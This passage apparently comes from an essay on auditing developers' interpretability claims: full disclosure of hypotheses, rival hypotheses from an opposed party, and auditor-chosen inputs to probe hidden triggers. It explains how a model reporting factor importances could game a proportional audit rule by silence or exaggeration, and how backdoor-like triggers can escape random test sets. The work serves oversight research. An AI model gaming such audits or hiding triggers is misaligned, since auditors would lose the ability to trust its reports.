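If the developer has to report every hypothesis and specification it tried, it can no longer hide the failures. Readers would see that, say, two out of five analyses had produced the favoured statement. The filing rule proposed for GPT-2 circuits also requires most of the analyses to agree.

The weakness is that the developer keeps the records. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving auditors access to logs of how a company uses its computers, and suggests that gaps in the logs could indicate an attempt to mislead. This should work well for large training runs but probably less well for interpretability experiments, because something as small as one of the Alpaca searches could easily go unnoticed among a large developer's ordinary work.

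### A rival hypothesis from an opposed party

Disclosure covers only the hypotheses that the developer tried, so the audit could also require someone with the opposite interest to propose at least one rival. Even a false rival is useful if it passes the same test but implies a different answer to the question at hand, because it shows the auditor that the test hasn't settled that question.

An auditor who spends all the available time on the developer's list creates a bad incentive, which *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses for a related case. A language model reports how important each of several factors was to its answer, and an auditor has time to check only some of them. Under one natural rule, the auditor checks factor $j$ with probability

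$$\sigma_j = k\,\frac{p_j}{\sum_l p_l},$$

where $k$ is the number of checks and $p_j$ is the importance that the model reported. With one check and reported values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the chances are 60%, 40% and zero. The auditor never looks at the third factor, even if it decided the answer. A report of all zeros leads to no checks, so the rule rewards silence. Adding a bonus for each reported factor that the auditor confirms creates the opposite problem, since it can then pay to exaggerate factors that had no effect.

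The paper solves the silence problem by guaranteeing every factor some chance of being checked, whatever the report contains. An audit could do the same by reserving part of its time for hypotheses that the developer didn't list.

Rival hypotheses could come from a second evaluator, or from a team that earns a bonus for each one that passes. Both sides should face the same limits on how they map a hypothesis onto the model. Whoever proposes the rivals would also need access comparable to the developer's, which companies may be reluctant to give to someone whose job is to prove them wrong. The rivals' failure is good evidence for the developer's hypothesis only if whoever proposed them was competent and tried hard.

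### Inputs that the auditor chooses

If the auditor chooses the inputs, the developer no longer controls the test data. This works best when the auditor also has a rival hypothesis, because the auditor can then choose inputs for which the two hypotheses make different predictions. Suppose the developer's hypothesis is that the model treats all users alike, and the rival hypothesis is that it treats employees of one company differently. The two make the same predictions for nearly everyone, so most random inputs can't distinguish them. A random sample of 2,000 prompts would probably include none from that company's employees. But the auditor can write 200 prompts as if from those employees, and if the rival hypothesis is right, the developer's hypothesis could fail on all 200.

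The auditor can also separate features that always occur together in the developer's data, for example by writing prompts that mention a supervisor but don't look like an exam. Both methods only help find triggers that the auditor or the rival's author has thought of, so the report should list the triggers the auditor tested and shouldn't claim that the model has no triggers.
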